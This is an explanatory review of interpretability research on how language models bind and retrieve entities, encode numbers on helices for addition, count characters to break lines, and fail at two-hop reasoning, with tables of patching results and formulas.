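Feng and Steinhardt studied how a model stores bindings, but not how it retrieves them. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the retrieval in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using short stories about what two characters believe. In a simplified example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

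Prakash and colleagues propose that the model first gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it was the first or second of its kind. Write C1 and C2 for the characters' IDs, O1 and O2 for the containers' and S1 and S2 for the drinks'. The answer then takes two fetches, which they call lookbacks:

1. The vectors at "Bob" and "bottle" hold C1 and O1, and those at "Carla" and "cup" hold C2 and O2.
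2. Heads copy these IDs to the drinks. "Beer" now has the address (C1, O1) and the payload S1, while "coffee" has the address (C2, O2) and the payload S2.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of C2 and O2 reach the final token and form the pointer (C2, O2).
4. In the binding lookback, this pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the model fetches S2.
5. In the answer lookback, S2 becomes the pointer. It matches the S2 at "coffee", and the model fetches the word "coffee".

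If the question were what Bob believes the cup contains, the pointer would be (C1, O2), which matches neither drink. The prompt's instructions require the answer "unknown" in this case.

### Predicting the effect of each swap

To test these steps, Prakash and colleagues patched vectors between stories and compared the model's answer with the one their algorithm predicts. They used 80 pairs of stories for each experiment. Readers can work out the predictions by hand with two variants of the example. The reversed story has the same events in the opposite order. In the new-drinks story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The question stays the same, and without a patch the answer to the original story is "coffee".

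| Vectors replaced in the original story | Taken from | What changes | Predicted answer | Layers where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final token | New drinks | Pointer S2 becomes S1 | beer | 34–52 |
| Final token | New drinks | Payload "coffee" becomes "tea" | tea | after 56 |
| Both drinks | Reversed | Addresses and payloads change places | beer | 33–38 |
| Characters and containers, with the drinks' vectors frozen | New drinks | Pointer (C2, O2) becomes (C1, O1) | beer | 20–34 |

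The two patches at the final token both copy a vector from the new-drinks story into the original story, and differ only in their layer. The right answer in the new-drinks story is the first drink, so before the answer lookback the final token holds the pointer S1. In the original story, S1 leads to "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story. This result is hard to explain unless the patched vector carried a pointer. A few layers later, the same patch produces "tea", because the word itself has reached the final token. This later patch, of the payload, gave the predicted answer in all 80 pairs, and the earlier pointer patch did so consistently.

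Swapping the drinks' vectors works differently. Beer comes second in the reversed story, so its vector there has the address (C2, O2) and the payload S2. After the patch, the question's pointer is still (C2, O2), but it now matches "beer" instead of "coffee".

The last experiment in the table has a control in which the drinks' vectors are free to change. The new IDs of the characters and containers then reach both the addresses and the pointer, which match as before, so the answer should stay "coffee". As expected, Prakash and colleagues found that the patch changed the answer reliably only when they froze the drinks' vectors.

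They also searched for the subspace that holds each signal. They computed singular vectors from 500 stream vectors and trained a mask to select the ones that best produced the predicted answer when patched. For the answer lookback, patching only these directions worked as well as replacing the whole vector. But a search that optimises the output could in principle find a dormant path, the problem Makelov and colleagues described. Patching whole vectors therefore gives stronger evidence that the model uses pointers, while the exact directions are less certain.

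### Matching heads to the signals

Prakash and colleagues then used the weights to find heads that could read these subspaces. Let the columns of $S$ be the singular vectors that hold the answer pointer. Let $\tilde{Q}_h$ be head $h$'s part of the layer's query matrix, after scaling each column of the full matrix to length one. The head's score is

$$\lVert \tilde{Q}_h S \rVert_F .$$

If the subspace has one direction, the score is the length of the query that the head would compute from a unit vector in that direction. The same calculation with the value matrix and the payload's subspace shows which heads could copy the answer. Both scores were highest for heads in later layers, which fits the timing of the answer lookback. Like the coupling coefficient, these scores show that a head could read the signal, not that it does on a given story. Prakash and colleagues made this comparison only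 for the answer lookback in Llama-3-70B.

Whole-vector patches indicated the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. All three models solve the task well, with accuracies between 88% and 97%, but most of the smaller models that Prakash and colleagues tried do not. The results therefore don't show what a model does when it often fails at the task. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, Llama-3-70B used similar signals at similar layers but in clearly different subspaces, so a model can apparently repeat an algorithm without reusing the same directions.

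### When one character can see the other

Some stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions. Bob should then believe that the cup contains coffee, so the model has to combine his ID with what Carla did. Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this, in which the sentence about visibility gets a visibility ID. One copy of the ID stays at that sentence as an address, and another moves to later tokens as a pointer.

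Researchers patched vectors from a story with visibility into one without it, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Patching the visibility sentence alone worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens alone worked after layer 31. In the layers between, only patching both worked. They conclude that patching only one end in these layers leaves the pointer and address mismatched.

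This is weaker evidence than the "beer" result. The same gap could appear if heads moved ordinary content gradually between layers 24 and 31, since each patch alone would then replace only part of it. Blocking attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences suggests that the payload is the observed character's ID, but Prakash and colleagues call this speculation. None of the three models consistently solved a version with three characters and visibility. Qwen2.5-14B solved the three-character version without visibility, and seemed to use the same binding and answer lookbacks.

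### What pointers make possible

Pointers let components find content without interpreting it. The QK circuit only has to match a few marks, and the OV circuit can copy whatever is stored beside the matching one. This is useful because a language model processes a story before it reaches the question. Ten characters and ten containers allow 100 questions, but the model needs only 30 ordering IDs to be ready for any of them, ten each for the characters, containers and contents.

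Pointers can also save the model from rewriting what it has stored. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) tested four Gemma and Llama models on texts in which box R contains a rabbit and box S a sock, and someone then swaps their contents. The models seemed to keep the original bindings and redirect the pointer when the question came, rather than update both boxes immediately. When asked about box R, they converted its ID to that of box S and fetched "sock" from its original position.

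In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy on this task, compared with 34% for random sets of heads. Oh and Demberg also replaced the attention pattern of one group of these heads with its pattern from a text where the answer was the object mentioned first. This raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original text, by 6.79. In a control where the answer's position was the same in both texts, the logit of the other text's answer rose by only 0.26, which is expected if the intervention changes only where the heads attend.

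*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) also found that models reread a binding from its source when they need it. In texts that gave two objects different colours, a probe at one object's token could decode the other object's colours almost as well as those of the object itself. The small advantage for the correct colours disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The information near an object therefore does not reliably predict which colour the model will retrieve for it.

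### Long lists and mixed mechanisms

Pointers become less reliable when many items have similar addresses. Feng and Steinhardt saw a sign of this when they replaced the IDs with other vectors from the same subspace. Models could use many of these vectors as IDs, but when the two IDs were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, the chance level for two pairs.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) showed that ordering is only one of three ways models retrieve an item from a longer list. The positional mechanism uses the item's place in the list, as in the story of Bob and Carla. The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find its partner. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that comes from the answer word and leads back to it.

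Reflexive pointers solve a problem with word order. In "Tim loves tea", attention cannot copy "tea" back to the earlier "Tim", so the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name marked with "tea". Instead, it can copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea" and use that pointer when the question mentions tea.

To separate the three mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the final token's vector between two lists:

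| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Source of the patch | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

In the source, Ann is in the second pair and loves pie. After the patch, a positional pointer leads to "jam" in the original list, a lexical pointer to "ale" and a reflexive pointer to "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

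An output of "pie" is ambiguous, because the patch might have carried the word itself rather than a pointer. So Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the source with "cod", which does not occur in the original list. When they patched the last layer before retrieval, the model did not output "cod", so the patch had carried a pointer, which had no match in the original list. When they patched one layer later, the model did output "cod", because the final token already contained the word.

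In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated for groups near the beginning and the end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for this. The pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B using a different method. In lists of ten, position explained the answers for the first three groups and the last one, but not for most of the groups in between.

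Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the mixture in a formula for the logit of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups the three pointers indicate. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also supports neighbouring groups, while the other two terms each support a single group. The width of the curve, $\sigma$, depends on the place in the list.

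On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B scored about 0.95. A model that always picks the group at $i_P$ scored 0.44, slightly less than a uniform guess. Much of that low score comes from ignoring the blur, since the bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84. The test also makes the three pointers indicate different items, whereas in ordinary text they indicate the same one. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional pointer indicate the same item as one of the others, the model consistently gave that item as its answer.

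Adding 10,000 tokens of filler text between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and almost eliminated the positional signal for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

A model can also answer wrongly after a successful fetch. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models lists of eight random word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. When a model answered wrongly, a probe at the final token still found the right word about 32% of the time on average, against 12.5% for guessing among the listed words. Because the pairs were new in each prompt, the probe could not have identified the word from a pointer such as "third pair". In these cases the word itself had probably reached the final token, but the model did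 not use it. Pushing the stream towards the word the probe had found raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points.

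## How numbers are passed on

Pointers only have to be distinct from one another, but quantities, such as the 36 in "36+59" or the number of characters so far on a line, must also be in a form that later components can add or compare. Language models often encode quantities as positions on circles or other curves that take up a few dimensions of the residual stream.

### Lines, separate directions and circles

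Suppose a component has to pass on a whole number from 0 to 99 by writing a vector no longer than 10. The simplest format spaces the numbers evenly along one direction, from −10 for 0 to 10 for 99, which leaves neighbouring numbers only 0.2 apart. At the other extreme, each number could have its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Any two numbers would then be 14.1 apart, but the format would need 100 dimensions, and 42 would be no nearer to 43 than to 90.

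Circles offer a compromise. Let one circle go round once every ten numbers and another once every hundred:

$$c(n) = 7.07\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{100}\right)$$

The factor 7.07 keeps the total length at 10. The fast circle gives the last digit and the slow one gives the rough size. The numbers 42 and 43 are close on the slow circle but 36 degrees apart on the fast one. The numbers 42 and 52 coincide on the fast circle and are 36 degrees apart on the slow one.

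| Format | Dimensions | Smallest distance between two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 1 | 0.2 |
| One circle (period 100) | 2 | 0.6 |
| Two circles (periods 10 and 100) | 4 | 4.4 |
| One direction per number | 100 | 14.1 |

If interference from other writes moves the vector a distance of 2, a component that reads the number from the line can get 52 instead of 42. On the two circles, 42 is still the nearest number whichever way the vector moves.

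A later component can decode a number from the circles with dot products. The dot product of $c(42)$ with $c(m)$ is 100 for $m = 42$ and at most about 90 for any other number. On the line, the dot product of 42's vector with another number's vector rises or falls steadily from one end to the other, so it never peaks at 42.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested whether a line would represent numbers precisely enough for addition in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to the model's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 after the first layer. The fit was almost perfect ($R^2 = 0.997$), but adding numbers along this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J gets over 80% of them right. The test, which they call preliminary, covers only one way of using a line.

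### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B encode a number $a$ roughly as a generalised helix, which combines a line with circles of several periods:

$$h_a \approx C\,\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big)^\top$$

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" models GPT-J's representation of a number $a$ using nine values: $a$ itself, plus a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A matrix $C$, fitted by regression, maps these values into the residual stream. Periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in an analysis of how GPT-J's vectors vary across the numbers from 0 to 360. The paper adds 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten.

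To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran it on problems such as "21+59=" and replaced the vector at "21" with the helix's approximation of the vector for 36. In the best layer, this raised the logit of 95 (36+59) by an average of 7.21. Patching in the real vector for 36 raised it by 8.34, an approximation built from the vectors' nine main directions of variation by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size by 3.09. The helix's circles without its line raised it by 6.83, so the line contributes little here. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. The helix did worse than the nine main directions on three other tasks, including whole-number division, so the vectors probably hold further information about numbers.

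GPT-J then adds in three stages:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token.
2. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum.
3. MLP layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the score of the answer.

On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles. With a period of 10, the number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Their sum is 540°, which is the same position as 180°, the angle for numbers ending in 5. With a period of 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum is 342°, the angle for 95.

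The stream cannot do this by itself, because adding two vectors does not add their angles. The identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

requires products, so something non-linear has to compute them. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP neurons use identities like this one, but they could not isolate the step. They did show that 1% of GPT-J's neurons are enough to solve 80% of the problems, and that the inputs of these neurons follow the expected periods.

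The format also helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of the wrong numbers it gives, 45.7% are exactly 10 too low and 27.9% are exactly 10 too high. Numbers ten apart share the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the slow circle, with period 100, separates them. If all four circles are equally strong and a perfect match scores 100, a number ten away scores 95 and a number one away scores only 28. Kantamneni and Tegmark also considered whether the model was failing to carry the one, but answers that were ten too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten.

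Other models may add differently. Some split numbers into single digits and so need extra steps to combine the digits. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that, in models trained on addition from scratch, the tokenizer determines whether periodic components emerge. It also reports that models with similar number codes can differ fundamentally in functional structure.

### One adder for many tasks

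In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) came closer to finding the missing multiplication in Llama-3.1-8B. Each MLP neuron in this model has two reading vectors, and it multiplies the two readings after passing one through an activation function. In layer 18, 28 neurons do most of the adding. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%.

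The same 28 neurons help to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. On these questions, about 17 of them read one quantity through each vector. For example, one neuron's first reading responds to starting hours that are multiples of five, and its second to delays that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five. The product of the two readings is large for "six hours after 15:00", where the answer, 21:00, also leaves a remainder of 1. Each neuron writes to the circle that has the same period as its activity, and the combined writes point to the sum. In plain addition, however, all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both readings.

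When Llama is asked which month is six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching a subspace between tasks. When they patched from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they patched from the question about August into an addition prompt, Llama answered 14, or sometimes 114. Across all questions about months, these two kinds of answer made up over 60% of Llama's responses to the addition prompts, and it never named a month, so it had passed on a number rather than a month.

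They found these subspaces by searching for directions that change the answer, and such directions could in principle work by activating a path Llama doesn't normally use. Ablating the subspaces damaged Llama's normal performance, which makes that less likely. How later layers convert 14 into February is still unknown. When Llama answered a question about months wrongly, patching its signal into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so many of these errors must arise during the conversion.

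Researchers at Anthropic found similar reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using attribution graphs. Haiku solves 36+59 along two paths:

- One path estimates the size. Features for "something near 36" plus "something near 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other determines the last digit. A lookup feature for one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

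Together they give 95. These paths resemble the slow and fast circles. However, each lookup feature covers only one pair of digits, while a rotation handles all pairs. Part of this difference may come from the method, because a transcoder has to describe any circle with separate features.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that never mention addition. In a table of astronomical observations, one observation starts at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so Haiku predicts that this one ends at minute 45. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku has to supply the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Suppressing the original feature had little direct effect on the output and acted mostly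 through later features for the sum.

Those later features also determine what Haiku does with the sum. In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer "9" by default. Other features represent the type of expression and indicate that a multiplication follows. Together, the two groups activate features that lead to 27. The lookup features can therefore do the same job whether their result is the answer or an intermediate step. The researchers did not explain how Haiku recognises that a journal reference calls for addition.

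### Counting characters to break a line

Many texts, such as old emails and source code, break lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model has to count the characters on the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. The input does not state how many characters each token has. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Haiku does this. The researchers replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones for widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability.

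Heads in the first layer estimate the character count by multiplying the number of tokens since the last break by about four, then correcting for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the heads respond over different ranges of the count. Suppose one head's output grows from 0 to 1 along the first axis over the first 20 characters and then stays constant, while another's grows from 0 to 1 along the second axis over the next 20. Their sum moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), so adding two straight outputs produces a bent path.

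In Haiku, the average vectors for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe can still predict the count well ($R^2 = 0.985$), so a successful linear probe does not show that a quantity lies on a line. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a line would need either very long vectors for large counts or tiny gaps between neighbouring counts. A curve can keep all the vectors at similar lengths. Its resolution is still limited, as probes after the second layer have a typical error of five characters.

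Deleting the six-dimensional subspace greatly increased the loss where the next token was a line break, but not elsewhere. In a second test, the line limit was 50 characters, the current line already had 42, and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for 42 with the average vector for another count, at the last two tokens and in three early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change Haiku's prediction of the line break. Haiku uses such counts without stating them. Later work found that they enter the J-space, the combinations of directions that make a model more likely to produce particular words, only when the model is asked for them.

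To detect the end of the line, an attention head compares the count at the current token with the width stored at the previous line break. If both were lengths along one direction, the dot product would multiply them. A count of 45 on a 50-character line would score 2,250, but a count of 60 on a 100-character line would score 6,000, although 40 characters remain. On a circle, with count $i$ at angle $\theta i$ and width $k$ at angle $\theta k$, the head's QK circuit can rotate one against the other, so that the score is proportional to

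$$\cos\big(\theta\,(k - i - \varepsilon)\big).$$

This is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line's width. The real curves are more complicated, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that align each count with a slightly larger width in this way.

The output of one such head is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so Haiku uses about three heads at a time, with different offsets. Each head's output lies nearly along a straight line, and the sum of the outputs traces a two-dimensional curve that separates all the distances in the relevant range. Later layers place the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the current line from words that don't. On real text, this boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5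 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Gurnee and colleagues also used their understanding of the mechanism to disrupt Haiku's prediction. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in the output of a program that compares versions of code. Inserting this string into ordinary prose drew the heads away from the previous line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

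Results from other models are more mixed. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), training a model to place its counts on an ideal helix gave a line-breaking error of 7.3 characters, compared with 8.4 for an evenly spaced line. Training on the task itself gave a lower error of 4.6, but the counts fitted the helix hardly better than before training ($R^2$ of 0.19 instead of 0.18). Deleting the helix had little effect at the line widths used in training, though the error grew on wider lines. A helix may therefore be a good format for counts even when a model does not mainly depend on it.

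### Curves and single directions

These codes conflict with a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that every feature is a single direction and that the stream is a sum of a few active features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) challenges the claim that every feature is a single direction. It calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could form a reducible feature, since each can vary without the other. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, since on a circle of radius 1 a horizontal coordinate of 1 forces the vertical one to be 0.

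Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions and looked at the part of the stream each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. They accept that these circles are linear in a weaker sense, because each lies in a subspace with few dimensions. The second half of the hypothesis also still holds, with small subspaces replacing some of the single directions.

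Defenders of single directions can describe a curve as a family of directions. Ten features, each active over its own range of counts, reproduce Haiku's counting curve closely. Two or three are active at a time, and their relative strengths give the positions in between. Gurnee and colleagues found very similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes, which suggests that a larger dictionary would not just cut the curve into smaller pieces. They regard the two descriptions as equivalent apart from reconstruction error. The curve is simpler, since one rotation replaces a table of connections between count features and width features. However, researchers have to know which quantity to look for before they can plot the curve, whereas they can find the features through dictionary training without knowing the quantity in advance.

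*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the points between known values mean anything, using the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers moved the vector for a weekday around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, which suggests seven separate states. The transitions were smoother when they intervened close to the output.

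Engels and colleagues found that early and late times of day shift a weekday's vector towards the neighbouring day. Gupta and colleagues later found such shifts too, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the vector halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour Llama predicted for an event, but moving it off the circle, in the direction that separates early from late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. In natural text, weekday vectors formed seven clusters with few between them.

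A model may represent each weekday as its own direction, with the seven directions arranged in a circle. Engels and colleagues concluded that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their weekday and month circles to calculate with dates. But a visible circle can also be irrelevant to a computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues found no circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had computed the sum in base ten.

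The evidence for a continuous curve is stronger for numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with a single period of 100 to GPT-J's vectors for all numbers that do not end in 3, and 93 still landed between 89 and 95. In Haiku, the vectors for 150 counts fill the gaps between only ten feature directions. But both codes represent whole numbers, so these results can't show whether the components that receive these vectors could use a point halfway between 42 and 43.

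## Why a correct result can go unread

A component can't use a result that is computed after it has run, even if the result is in the right format. A transformer's layers run in order, so a result that layer 20 writes can reach only the layers above it. The same limit applies when the model processes later tokens, because a head in layer 5 reads every earlier position as it stood at layer 5. The model can return a result to its first layer only by outputting it as a word, which it then reads as input.

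Whether a result can be read depends on depth. It can be read if a component later in the network can use it and the result is still legible at that point.

### The spouse of the performer of Imagine

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to find John Lennon, whom the prompt does not name, and then his wife, Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Lennon the bridge entity. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers at which the bridge and the answer appear in six models. They built the questions from Wikidata and dropped those that a model could answer from a partial prompt such as "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions a model got right with questions it got wrong despite being able to answer each hop separately.

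A method called Patchscopes was used to find out what a vector encodes. The vector was inserted into a second prompt, replacing a placeholder that came after short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. If the model continued with John Lennon, he was counted as encoded in the vector.

They also tried to repair the failures with back-patching. They saved the vector at one token from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and put the vector into an earlier layer at the same token. This gave the model more layers to finish. The table gives the average layer at which the bridge first appeared at "Imagine" and the answer first appeared at the final "is", for both correct and failed questions. It also gives the share of failures that back-patching repaired.

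| Model (layers) | Bridge: correct / failed | Answer: correct / failed | Repaired at "Imagine" / at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 / 9.1 | 16.2 / 17.5 | 41% / 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 / 7.4 | 16.9 / 16.9 | 32% / 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 / 11.9 | 13.5 / 17.2 | 39% / 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 / 29.2 | 30.7 / 35.9 | 57% / 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 / 4.9 | 14.1 / 13.6 | 66% / 56% |
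| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 / 6.3 | 13.5 / 17.2 | 63% / 62% |

In every model, the bridge appeared before the answer on average. Information about the bridge moved to the last token mostly in the middle layers. Biran and colleagues suggest that the second hop often fails because the layers that store the fact about Lennon's wife have already run by the time the bridge appears. But the bridge appeared later on failed questions in only four of the six models, so a late first hop can't explain every failure. The averages also leave out the many questions where Patchscopes never found the bridge.

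The repair rates are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has about 500 such pairs. Some patches may have disturbed the model and produced the right answer by chance. At "Imagine", most successful patches came from low layers, so they probably helped the model to finish the first hop. The patches at "is" fit the hypothesis better, since they worked best when they moved a vector from an upper layer to a low one. *Hopping Too Late* does not offer back-patching as a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose. *Auto-Patching* (2025) trains a classifier to choose which vectors to patch, and reports better results on two-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset.

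Models that answer questions about pictures seem to have a similar problem. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that, in three LLaVA-type models, probe accuracy is poor in the early layers and rises sharply only from the middle layers on. By then, the layers that recall facts may already have run.

Newer and larger models still fail at two-hop questions. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B on invented facts, and neither could combine two of them without writing out the intermediate step. They could succeed when one of the two facts was real. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) put all the facts in the prompt. Each prompt contained three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about a birth year. Transformers with eight billion parameters, trained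 on a trillion tokens, got about 50% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. Adding recurrent layers did not make the models reliable.

### What the upper layers learn

The upper layers may lack the second fact, or they may have it but be unable to look it up from the bridge's vector. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. The model saw every fact on its own, but 5% of the facts never appeared in two-hop training examples.

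The model learned to answer new two-hop questions whenever the second fact came from the 95%, even if the first did not, but its accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact came from the other 5%.

The model had a vector for the bridge entity by layer 5, and this vector was not the problem. Late in training, Zhang and colleagues could usually replace it with a vector for the same entity from a different fact without changing the answer. The lower layers therefore represent an entity in much the same format, whichever fact led to it.

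When the model answers a single-fact question, the lower layers already find the answer, so the upper layers learn only to pass it to the output. A single linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduces this step almost perfectly. Single-fact questions therefore don't train the upper layers to look up the remaining 5% of facts from an entity's vector. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the upper layers on those facts, using vectors as input instead of tokens. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially, although this extra training contained no two-hop examples.

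In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) give the training text a larger role. They trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered up to 97% of single-fact questions correctly but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Adding two-hop statements about some of the people raised accuracy on questions about them to as much as 76%, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1–2%. The statements helped when they left out the bridge but not when they only named it, which suggests that the model has to practise finding the bridge internally.

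Karmim and colleagues conclude that such exposure is necessary. This fits Zhang and colleagues' account, in which the upper layers learn to look up a fact only if training requires it. It would also explain why one real fact helped in the GPT-4o experiment, since real facts appear in many contexts during pretraining. But exposure is probably necessary only in an ordinary transformer, because Zhang and colleagues later avoided the need for it by reusing layers.

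In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) question whether models work hop by hop. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, they could decode the answer at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, before they could decode the first bridge at the subject (layer 5.6). They propose that early layers recall many related entities at once and that later attention heads select among them. If so, back-patching would work by restoring this early recall.

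Liu and colleagues found no such reversal on two-hop questions, so the order Biran and colleagues observed still holds there. It is also unclear how much Llama 3 uses the early answer, because disturbing its early layers at the last tokens had a much weaker effect than disturbing them at the subject. The effect at the last tokens was stronger in GPT-J, an older and weaker model.

### Drift, shrinkage and erasure

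A result can also become illegible on its way to a suitable reader. Suppose a component writes $\Delta_u$ for "Lennon" and $\Delta_v$ for "McCartney", and the layers in between respond by adding $D_u$ or $D_v$. If normalisation divides the stream by the same $\sigma$ in both cases, the input to a later neuron with reading vector $r$ differs by

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\, r^\top\big[(\Delta_u - \Delta_v) + (D_u - D_v)\big].$$

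This difference can vanish because the neuron reads a different direction, because $\sigma$ has grown, or because the layers in between have cancelled the original write.

**Drift.** A write does not rotate by itself as it moves up the network. But later components can encode the same property along new directions, and later readers learn to read those. The usual evidence comes from comparing two ways of turning an intermediate vector into a prediction. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to the stream at layer $\ell$. The tuned lens first translates the stream with a learned matrix and a constant:

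$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,(W_\ell\, h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The tuned lens multiplies the hidden state at layer $\ell$ by a matrix $W_\ell$ and adds a vector $b_\ell$ before applying the unembedding. Researchers train $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ separately for each layer to bring the resulting prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. For example, suppose layer 10 encodes the next word along $(0, 1)$ but the unembedding reads along $(1, 0)$. The logit lens misses the word because it applies the unembedding directly, while the tuned lens can learn to rotate the vector by 90 degrees so that the unembedding can read it.

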